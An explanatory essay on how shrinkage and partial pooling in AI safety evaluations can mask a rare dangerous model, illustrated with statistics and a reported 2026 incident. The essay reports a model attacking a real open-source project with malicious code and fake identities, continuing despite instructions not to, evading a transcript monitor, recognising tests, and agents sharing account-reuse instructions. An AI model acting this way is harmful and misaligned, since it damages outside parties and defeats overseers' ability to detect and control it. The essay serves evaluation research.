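# When shrinkage toward the average hides rare dangerous behavior in model evaluations

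## How evaluations count rare dangerous behavior

In a dangerous-behavior evaluation, researchers have an AI model attempt each of a set of tasks several times and count how often it does something it should not do, such as sabotaging the work, deceiving a person or attacking a computer outside its assignment. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, and the counts inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The counts are usually small because a serious behavior may occur in only one attempt in a hundred or one in a million, while a test may consist of a few dozen attempts. Evaluators therefore often have to judge a model on three occurrences, one or none. A standard way to reduce the noise in such small counts is to pull each model's score toward the group average. This works well for most purposes, but it can hide the one dangerous model in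 a group by moving its score closer to the others.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organization, was measuring how well seven AI models could hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, working alone over many steps. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the models could do. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It had also used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August,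 found no real-world harm.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organizations without authorization. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44.

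In October AISI (2026) followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For the technical report, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it submitted the code and let it continue in a simulator with no internet connection. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

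Those replays start after the plan is made and the groundwork laid, so they measure how hard the attack is to stop but are little help in estimating how often a model begins one. To measure that, the same team ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges that varied in their details, with each model attempting each challenge two to five times. The table gives the fraction of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

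| Model | Runs | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

### Runs, hits, rates and graders

Most evaluations of this kind test a set of models on a set of tasks. Each model attempts each task several times, because its behavior can vary between attempts. Each attempt is a *run*. The table above summarizes 3,100 runs.

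A run counts as one *hit* if the dangerous behavior occurred in it, no matter how many times. Mythos 5's 17 unauthorized actions in July occurred in nine runs, and AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity. An evaluator who counted actions would therefore treat one bad run as many separate pieces of evidence.

The *rate* is the true probability that a run is a hit. The evaluator sees only the observed fraction, which is hits divided by runs. For Mythos 5 in July, this fraction was 9/43, or 21%.

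An evaluation also needs a *grader*, the person, program or model that decides what counts as dangerous behavior. In July AISI combined an automated scan of the transcripts with reading by experts, and in October a model, Opus 5, classified the runs. The grader's threshold can change the result a good deal. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of its runs but created a fake identity in 27%, so its score would more than triple if the grader counted creating a fake identity. Most of its runs also reached the limit on how much text the model can handle before their planned end, and Järviniemi and colleagues think longer runs could have produced more hits.

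The rarer a behavior is, the more a grader's mistakes matter. Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags one in 100 harmless runs. A test of 1,000 runs will then yield, on average, one real hit and about ten false ones. Missed cases are harder to notice than false flags. After a separate incident involving Mythos 5 during Anthropic's own testing, Anthropic concluded that the monitor it uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged the conduct, because the model's reasoning had explained it away.

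### What a model can do and what it tends to do

AISI distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which have to establish whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. It calls the latter "a significantly harder scientific problem". Part of the difference is in how results are counted. A model that has broken into a difficult network once is able to do it, so AISI could report useful success rates for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, from five or ten runs. When an evaluation measures a tendency, a single instance proves only that the behavior is possible, and evaluators still need to know how often it happens. The July test was a capability evaluation that produced evidence about a tendency by accident.

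In practice, it is hard to separate a model's unwillingness to attack from its inability to do so. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack in the simulated challenges, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their written reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. The other models mostly wrote that the attack was out of bounds or harmful. GPT-5.5's clean record over 500 runs is therefore partly due to obstacles. In the replays of the July incident, where much of the preparation was already done, it frequently continued the attack.

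A rate therefore depends on which tasks were run and what counted as a hit. AISI recorded attempted delivery in 0.3% of its runs of Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the same model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of separate simulations by Anthropic, about a hundred times as often.

A model may also behave well because it has recognized the test. In only 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed. More runs of the same test would not settle this, because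 they would only measure the rate under test conditions more precisely, and that rate may differ from the rate in real use.

### What a count of zero allows

Evaluations often find no dangerous behavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a similar result for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, with the warning that it does not show that sabotage will never happen.

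Call the rate *p* and suppose that the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* grows, a clean record becomes less and less plausible. By convention the line is at 5%, so the largest rate still compatible with the record solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Hence

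*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, no hits in *n* runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. Zero hits in 50 runs allows a rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 1,000 allows up to about 0.3%. The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, at least 95 of every 100 such tests would produce a hit. Concluding that this model's rate is *probably* below the bound also requires an assumption about which rates were likely before the test began.

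The July test gave good reason to suspect Mythos 5, but only very weak grounds for clearing any of the five models that had no hits. Those five had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if the runs were split about evenly. Nine runs without a hit are compatible with a rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5. (The 28% comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for so few runs.) A model with a true rate of 21% would get through nine runs without a hit about one time in eight.

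The larger October test gives tighter bounds. Opus 5.5 had no hits in 300 runs, which puts its rate on those tasks below about 1%. GPT-5.5 had none in 500, which puts its rate below about 0.6%. Mythos 5.1 had one hit in 300. With one hit, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, which gives a bound of 1.6%. The two Anthropic models could easily have the same rate, or Opus 5.5's could be higher, despite the difference between zero hits and one.

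Rates estimated from small counts above zero are no more certain than those estimated from counts of zero. The 3 attacks in 25 replays with an explicit prohibition are a rate of 12%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%.

All of these bounds assume independent runs, but runs are often not fully independent. AISI's 500 runs of GPT-5.5 were five repeats of each of 100 scenarios. If every repeat of a scenario had the same outcome, the 500 runs would carry only as much information as 100, and the bound would be 3% instead of 0.6%. The correct bound is presumably somewhere between the two. In July, the runs could also affect one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

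### A small rate at a large scale

In actual use, the expected number of dangerous runs is the rate of dangerous behavior times the total number of runs. At a million runs a day, a bound of 0.3% still allows for an expected 3,000 dangerous runs a day. At the same volume, a rate of one in a million means about one a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it is above 99.9%.

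If a model behaves dangerously once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a one in a thousand chance of catching it. By the rule of three, evaluators would need three million runs without the behavior to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Few evaluators can do that many runs of a task that takes a model hours, so some researchers try to forecast behavior in large deployments from small tests.

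Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model mistakenly given internet access had broken into real systems, then a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, which reviewed them and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

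Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the wider set includes many transcripts, such as those of tests unrelated to hacking, in which the model presumably had little occasion to attack anything. Anyone who quotes a rate for a rare behavior has to specify which runs it covers. For a release decision, the relevant runs are those in which the model has an opportunity for the behavior.

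### Ranking and alarm

An evaluator with a table of runs and hits may want to know which model is better on the whole. For this *ranking* question, an error matters about equally whichever model it affects and whether it is too high or too low, and a good method is one whose estimates are close to the truth on average across the group. Partial pooling, which estimates each model's rate from its own runs and the other models' runs together, usually does well by that standard.

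The evaluator may instead want to know whether any model in the table is dangerous. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this *alarm* question, because a method can be nearly right about nineteen models and badly wrong about the twentieth, the only dangerous one. Missing a danger is also worse than raising a false alarm, since a false alarm leads to more testing and perhaps a delayed release, while a missed danger exposes everyone who uses the product.

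In the July test, AISI found 10 hits in 122 runs across all seven models, or 8%. That average fits neither Mythos 5, at 21%, nor the other six models, which had one hit in 79 runs, or about 1%. Someone ranking the models might reasonably move Mythos 5's figure some way toward the average, since 43 runs is a small sample and part of the 21% may be due to chance. On July 28, AISI's security team acted on a single run rather than an average. It found a model attacking a real software project and stopped every run of the evaluation within about an hour.

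## How pooling and shrinkage improve rankings

Suppose twenty models all have a true rate of 0.5% and each gets 50 runs. The probability that a model has no hits in 50 runs is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, so each has a 22% chance of at least one hit. On average, four or five of the twenty will have at least one. One hit in 50 runs is 2%, so those models will show at least four times their true rate, while the rest show zero. There is also a 41% chance that some model gets two or more hits and shows 4% or higher. Ranking these models by observed fraction would order them entirely by luck. An evaluator who investigated every model at 2% or above would follow an average of four or five false leads in each round of testing, mostly on different models each time.

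Public leaderboards have the same problem in a milder form, because whoever comes first in a crowded field has usually had some luck as well as skill. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck contributed to the top scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks on which 173 AI systems had scores. Two systems shared first place at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues attributed about 0.9 percentage points of that to luck. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. On a benchmark with only 50 tasks, the estimated contribution of luck was 3.9 points. To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked the systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winners' scores were off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

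The order of neighbors in a ranking is even less certain. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) audited 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beats the model ranked just below it, and found statistical support for three. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, the weaker of two agent-and-model pairings came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws of three runs per pairing.

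These benchmarks measure common outcomes. Estimates of how often rare behaviors occur are much noisier relative to the rate being measured. A score of 79% from 500 tasks has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.8 points, about a fortieth of the score. An estimate of a 0.5% rate from 50 runs has a standard error of 1.0 point, twice the rate.

### From no pooling to partial pooling

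With *no pooling*, the evaluator estimates each model's rate only from that model's runs. With *complete pooling*, the evaluator combines all the runs and estimates a single rate for every model.

Complete pooling would be clearly wrong for AISI's July test, where Mythos 5 stood far above the rest, but it is exactly right for the twenty identical models. It bases the estimate on 1,000 runs instead of 50, and the standard error falls from 1.0 point to 0.2. Real groups are usually somewhere in between: the models differ, but by less than their raw scores suggest. Partial pooling is a compromise whose terms depend on how much they differ:

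estimate = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × group mean

*w* = between-model variance / (between-model variance + sampling variance)

A variance is a squared standard deviation. The *between-model variance* measures how much the models' true rates differ, and the *sampling variance* measures how far chance moves a model's score from its true rate. When the models differ a lot and each has many runs, *w* is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. It is close to 0 if the models are alike or the runs are few, which puts the estimates near the group mean.

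Now suppose the twenty models' true rates differ a little, with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 50 runs each, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so *w* is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A model with one hit has a raw score of 2%, and its estimate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%. A model with no hits gets 0.4%. With 500 runs each, the sampling variance would be ten times smaller and *w* would rise to 0.71.

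This weighting comes from a trade between two kinds of error, which Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, works through in small steps. Write σ² for the sampling variance and *d* for the distance between one model's true rate and the group mean. A raw score is right on average, but it has an expected squared error of σ². Shrinkage multiplies the noise by *w* and so cuts this part to *w*²σ². In exchange it adds a bias of (1 − *w*)*d*, because the estimate now leans toward the mean. The expected squared error becomes

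*w*²σ² + (1 − *w*)²*d*²,

which is smallest when *w* = *d*²/(*d*² + σ²). A model whose true rate is far from the mean should therefore keep most of its own score. Rasmusen calls this the oracle estimator, since one would have to ask an oracle for the true value to calculate it. Partial pooling replaces the unknown *d*² with its average over the whole group, which is the between-model variance. All models with the same number of runs then get the same weight, even if one of them is unlike the rest and should have kept more of its score.

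The between-model variance is also unknown, but the evaluator can estimate it from the data. Raw scores vary because of real differences between models and because of chance. The evaluator can calculate how much variance chance alone should produce and subtract it from the variance of the scores in the table to estimate how much the models really differ. If nothing remains, the estimate is zero and every model gets the group mean. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because the prior comes from the same data as the scores. A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the between-model variance as well.

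### Counting the prior as extra runs

The formula with *w* suits scores whose chance errors follow a bell curve. Errors in counts of rare hits do not. At a rate of 0.5%, the expected number of hits in 50 runs is a quarter of a hit, and the actual number is nearly always zero or one. For such counts, evaluators can use the *beta-binomial* model. It describes the spread of true rates with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. If a model has *h* hits in *n* runs, the average of its posterior is

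estimate = (*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The prior works as if the evaluator had already watched *a* + *b* runs and seen *a* hits. Taking *a* = 1 and *b* = 199 gives a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the example above. One hit in 50 runs then gives 2/250, or 0.8%, and no hits gives 1/250, or 0.4%. These match the earlier answers because the 50 real runs, out of 250 in total, get a weight of 0.2.

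*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) applies this formula to the skills of AI agents, where a controller has to judge each skill from a handful of successes and failures. It describes the same tradeoff of more bias for less variance, and adds that the prior does not guarantee better performance. The prior's effect depends on how many extra runs it represents and whether the success rate assumed for those runs is right.

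*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the prior. In its example, two simulated models take three tests. Model B is truly better on the first, with an accuracy of 52.5% against 50%, and equal on the others. The first test has only 200 questions, and resampling the results, a method without a prior, fails to establish that B is better. With a prior worth 4,000 questions, the analysis correctly favors B, but that prior was centered on the two models' true accuracies on the test. The 200 observed answers make up less than 5% of the total, so the correct conclusion came mostly from the prior. The data would have had just as little influence on an equally strong prior centered on the wrong values.

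### The James-Stein result

Partial pooling can reduce expected total error even when the quantities being estimated are unrelated. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula for estimating three or more unknown means from one measurement of each, where the measurements are independent and their errors follow bell curves with the same known variance. The formula moves all the measurements toward a chosen point, and its estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, *whatever the true means are*.

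If the units make the sampling variance equal to 1, the James-Stein weight for *k* means is

*w* = 1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the chosen point. Widely scattered measurements make *S* large, so they move very little. The expected total squared error of the raw measurements is *k*. The James-Stein error is only 2 when all the true means lie exactly on the chosen point, so with twenty means it can fall from 20 to 2. As the true means move away from that point, the advantage fades toward nothing but never becomes a loss.

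The result covers total expected squared error across the group, so the error for a single member can still increase. In a group of 18, one member's expected squared error can be as much as 4.6 times that of its raw measurement (Efron and Morris, 1975, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*). The theorem also assumes bell-shaped errors, so it does not strictly apply to a few hits in 50 runs, but shrinkage still reduces variance while adding bias.

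### Eighteen baseball players

Fourteen years after the theorem appeared, few people were using it. Some distrusted total squared error as a standard, and others doubted that the gain was worth the trouble. John Tukey, a leading statistician, had said in 1972 that the gain would not exceed ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris responded by testing the method on baseball data, where estimates can be checked against results at the end of the season.

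A batting average is the fraction of a player's official turns at bat, or at-bats, that succeed. Efron and Morris used the averages of 18 major-league players, each with 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season, to predict how each would bat for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from other years to be exceptionally good, because they expected an extreme player to be hard for the method to predict. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

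The early averages ran from .156 to .400 (15.6% to 40%), with a mean of .265. Efron and Morris estimated that real differences in ability among these players were about half as large as the chance error in 45 at-bats. Their formula therefore kept 21% of each player's distance from the mean. The table shows six of the 18 players.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
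| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Efron and Morris measured errors on a scale that gives every average about the same sampling variance. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunk ones, a reduction of 71%. The shrunk estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. The early averages were also a poor guide to which players were good. Munson had the second-lowest early average but batted better than everyone except Clemente for the rest of the season.

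Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. His raw average was .054 too high as a forecast, and his shrunk estimate was .056 too low. A total of squared errors treats these two misses almost the same, but an alarm that triggers on high estimates can miss a case when the estimate is too low. Efron and Morris had anticipated the problem and also tried a version that capped how far any estimate could move, which came closer for Clemente.

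### When shrinkage changes the order

Shrinkage made the baseball estimates more accurate but left the players in the same order. All 18 had the same number of at-bats and therefore the same *w*, so every score moved the same fraction of the way to the mean and none could pass another. The order changes only when some members have more data than others. Efron and Morris show this with a second example, infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more cases than expected, but its figure was very uncertain. Shrinkage removed 88% of that excess, and the city dropped from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest raw rate had 21% more cases than expected, and its figure was much more precise. Shrinkage removed only 10% of its excess, and it moved up to first.

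AI evaluations often have uneven data as well, as AISI's July test did. Some evaluators deliberately make the data more uneven by ending tests on a task once its result looks settled. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a method for doing this and recommends partial pooling particularly because of the unevenness it creates. Without partial pooling, the models with the fewest runs tend to end up at the top and bottom of a table.

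### How AI evaluators use partial pooling

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) published *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for this kind of analysis, along with software. Cost was a large part of the motivation. A single task for an AI agent often costs hundreds of dollars, according to the institute's summary of *HiBayES*. The approximations behind conventional tests and error bars need roughly 20 to 30 data points per group to hold, and many agent evaluations have fewer. Luettgau and colleagues argue that partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per group, because each group's estimate draws on data from the others.

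Their first worked example estimates how well one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does in two domains, coding and reasoning. The number of correct answers in each domain follows a binomial distribution, the usual one for counting successes in independent attempts. The framework converts each success probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, so that a bell curve can describe how the domains vary around a common mean. The spread of that curve has a prior too: the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero, with a scale of 0.1. (A second spread, which governs the common mean, has a scale of 0.5.)

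Setting the scale to 0.1 means strongly expecting the domains to be alike. Around a success rate of 50%, a spread of 0.1 in log-odds puts most groups between 45% and 55%. Around a rate of 0.5%, it would put most between 0.4% and 0.6%. The prior did little harm in the example because the 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions provided enough data to easily outweigh it, giving estimates of 47% and 84%. A few dozen runs with one or two hits would do much less to outweigh it. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is open to criticism, but argue that making an assumption explicit lets other researchers challenge it. They recommend simulating data from the prior beforehand to see whether it looks plausible.

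In the same example, pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, mainly because there were five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains and gives it a wide interval, since two domains are little evidence about a third. In another example, four models attempted the tasks of GAIA, a test for AI agents, with only ten repeats per task because of the cost. On many tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for such variation, fitted the results better than a plain binomial one.

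Researchers have also used partial pooling to study dangerous capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares how novices did on five tasks with a language model's help or with only the internet. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without pooling across the tasks, and chose a pooled one because it better predicted results left out of the fit. This is a sensible test of average accuracy, but one unusual task could influence it only a little.

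The most direct evidence that pooling makes AI scores more accurate comes from Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024). In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, they estimated a model's accuracy on narrow topics with only ten or so benchmark questions each. They compared the raw score on each topic, a prediction from related topics and other information, and an empirical Bayes combination of the two. The combination uses the weighting formula given earlier but moves each score toward its own prediction instead of a common mean. To test the three methods, they drew small samples from large question sets 1,000 times and treated the score on the full set as the true score. On multiple-choice questions, the combination's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the raw scores and 20% lower than that of the predictions. Its 95% confidence intervals were also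 about a fifth narrower, but somewhat less reliable. On most datasets, they contained the true score at least 90% of the time, averaged over all topics.

Pooling did not always reduce error. On text-generation tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.0010. Combining them with predictions raised it to 0.0016, and the predictions alone had an error of 0.0195. The raw scores were already precise because most BIG-bench topics had many questions, so there was little noise for pooling to remove.

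The best recent evidence on rankings comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analyzed nine benchmarks for AI agents. Only nine of the 54 models had been run on all nine benchmarks, so a model's plain average can depend on which ones it was run on. Hardy and colleagues fitted one partially pooled analysis to all the results and estimated the part of each model's performance that persisted across benchmarks. They compared the rankings from these estimates and from the plain averages with rankings on four benchmarks outside the analysis, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for the plain averages. The pooled estimates did better on all four outside benchmarks, but three of these had only six or seven models in common with the analysis.

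Even after pooling, the order of many neighboring models was still close to chance. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) propose giving each model a range of plausible ranks instead of a single one. Their method leaves the scores unchanged and reports how uncertain the order is, so readers can see when a model's rank might be due to luck.

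## How shrinkage hides an outlier

Suppose an evaluator tests twenty models for sabotage, with 50 runs each, and will release only models whose sabotage rate is at most 2%. One model sabotages its task in three runs, an observed rate of 6%. The other nineteen do so in two runs combined, so the group average is 5 in 1,000 runs, or 0.5%. The evaluator has the same prior as in the previous section, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 199, written Beta(1, 199). This prior comes from earlier rounds of testing and counts as 200 extra runs with one case of sabotage, which is also 0.5%.

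Updating this prior takes two additions. The three hits raise *a* from 1 to 4, and the 47 clean runs raise *b* from 199 to 246. The posterior is Beta(4, 246), and its mean is

(1 + 3) / (1 + 199 + 50) = 4/250 = 1.6%.

The estimate keeps only a fifth of the distance between the model's observed rate and the average, so the model that sabotaged 6% of its runs has an estimate below the limit. An evaluator who looks only at that estimate will release the model. A fourth sabotaged run would raise the estimate to exactly the 2% limit, and it would take five, or one run in ten, to exceed it.

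With more runs at the same observed 6%, the prior matters less:

| Runs | Hits | Weight of own score | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.6% | 26.5% |
| 200 | 12 | 0.50 | 3.3% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.83 | 5.1% | over 99.9% |

The posterior mean crosses the limit at about 75 runs. Below that number, a model that sabotages 6% of its runs passes.

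### What the mean leaves out

The last column of the table gives the probability that a model's rate exceeds 2%, calculated from the same posterior as the mean. Before the test, this probability is 0.98¹⁹⁹, or about 1.8%. After three hits in 50 runs, it is about 26.5%, roughly fifteen times as high. An evaluator who reports only "1.6%, under the limit" leaves out a roughly one-in-four chance that the model is over the limit.

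Shrinkage hides outliers even when the prior is exactly right. If the true rates of 10,000 models follow Beta(1, 199), about 180 of the models have a rate above 2%. With 50 runs each, only about three of the 10,000 will get the at least five hits needed to lift a posterior mean above 2%. Each mean is the best single guess about its model, but the list of means has far too few high values. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) explains the Ghosh-Louis theorem, which shows that, in general, a set of posterior means varies less than one should expect the true values to vary. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for the true rates and 0.22 for the posterior means.

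Epidemiologists met the same problem when they mapped rare diseases across small districts. In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* (2004), Richardson, Thomson and colleagues simulated disease counts for 532 Yorkshire districts and raised the risk in some of them. Their standard statistical model pulled each district's estimate toward those of its neighbors and toward the overall level. Where the true risk was three times normal and about five cases were expected, the posterior mean was typically only about half the true value. But a rule that flagged a district whenever the posterior probability of an above-normal risk exceeded 80% found such districts almost every time. Where the risk was double and about 20 cases were expected, the posterior mean was only 1.23 times normal, yet the rule still found at least three-quarters of the districts. It flagged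 fewer than 10% of the ordinary ones. Smaller increases were harder to find, and the rule had only about a 50% chance of flagging a district where the risk was 1.5 times normal and 20 cases were expected.

By the same rule, the model with three hits would stand out. The probability that a model's rate is above the group average of 0.5% is 65% after one hit, 87% after two, and 96% after three. An evaluator who wanted to ignore two hits, which harmless models often produce by luck, could set the cutoff at 95%.

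Luettgau and colleagues make a similar argument about safety thresholds. If the threshold for concern is 25% correct answers on a test, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are about equally worrying, and a point estimate gives no guidance on how to respond to either. They recommend decision criteria based on probabilities.

However, reporting the whole posterior recovers only part of the signal. If the evaluator had treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, three hits in 50 runs would give a 98% probability that the rate exceeds 2%. The pooled analysis lowers that probability to 26.5% and gives no sign that the prior and the data disagree. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) points out that this kind of updating averages the prior and the data, and the conflict does not show up as extra uncertainty. For example, an evaluator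 who started from Beta(3, 197), with a mean of 1.5%, and then saw one hit in 50 runs would reach the same posterior, Beta(4, 246), even though that prior and the data agree well.

### A prior with almost no room for a dangerous model

Under the Beta(1, 199) prior, the probability that a model has a rate of 6% or more is about one in 220,000. Three hits in 50 runs are 19 times as probable at a rate of 6% as at 1%, which is fairly strong evidence. But the prior makes a rate near 1% about 28,600 times as probable as one near 6%, which is far too large a difference for that evidence to overcome.

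A distribution has *light tails* if its probability falls off this quickly away from the center. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2025) traces the over-shrinkage of exceptional cases, such as the baseball player Roberto Clemente, to light-tailed priors used together with squared error. With a bell-shaped prior, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way to the mean, so the most exceptional cases move farthest, without limit. The beta prior behaves the same way. It moves the estimate for a model with three hits in 50 runs from 6% to 1.6%, a change of 4.4 points, and the estimate for one with ten hits from 20% to 4.4%, a change of 15.6 points.

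Pericchi and Pérez reject making the prior wider because that reduces the shrinkage of every case in equal proportion, including the ordinary ones. A prior with the same mean but the weight of 50 runs instead of 200 would raise the estimate for three hits to 3.25%. It would also raise the estimate for two hits to 2.25%, and the evaluator would again be reacting to chance results.

When data conflict with a prior, the conclusion can also depend on small details of that prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) shows this with a beta prior and yes-or-no data. When the data fitted the prior, no other prior could have made them more than 1.4 times as probable. When the data were so surprising that such a result had a probability of six in a million under the prior, another prior could have made them 46,000 times as probable. For three hits in 50 runs under Beta(1,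 199), the factor is a modest 37, but that is enough to change the decision. If the evaluator believed that one model in 100 had a rate of 6% and that the other 99 followed Beta(1, 199), the posterior mean would be 2.8% and the model would fail. Whether it passes therefore depends on a belief about one model in 100, and a few rounds of testing twenty models provide very little evidence about whether that belief is right.

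### An error measure that ignores direction

The posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. By that measure, reporting 1.6% for a model whose rate is 6% is as bad as reporting 6% for a model whose rate is 1.6%, because both estimates are off by 4.4 points. But the underestimate leads to the release of a model that commits sabotage, which is much worse than the extra testing that follows from the overestimate.

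An evaluator can give errors on dangerous models more weight. If the weight is the square of the true rate, the best estimate for the model with three hits becomes 6/252, or 2.4%, which is over the limit. Ordinary squared error with the prior Beta(3, 199) gives the same estimate. Pericchi and Pérez show that, in general, multiplying the loss by a weight has the same effect on the estimate as multiplying the prior by that weight. An evaluator can therefore get the same estimate by treating high rates as more important or as more probable. I expect the two to be hard to tell apart in a published estimate, so it helps if evaluators state which one they mean.

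Partial pooling is also designed to keep the group's total error small, and the nineteen ordinary models largely determine the weight of 0.2 that each of the twenty models' own scores gets. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2023), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, call this the "tyranny of the majority". If the twentieth model's true rate is 6%, the oracle formula from the previous section would give its own score a weight of 0.73 and produce an estimate of 4.5%.

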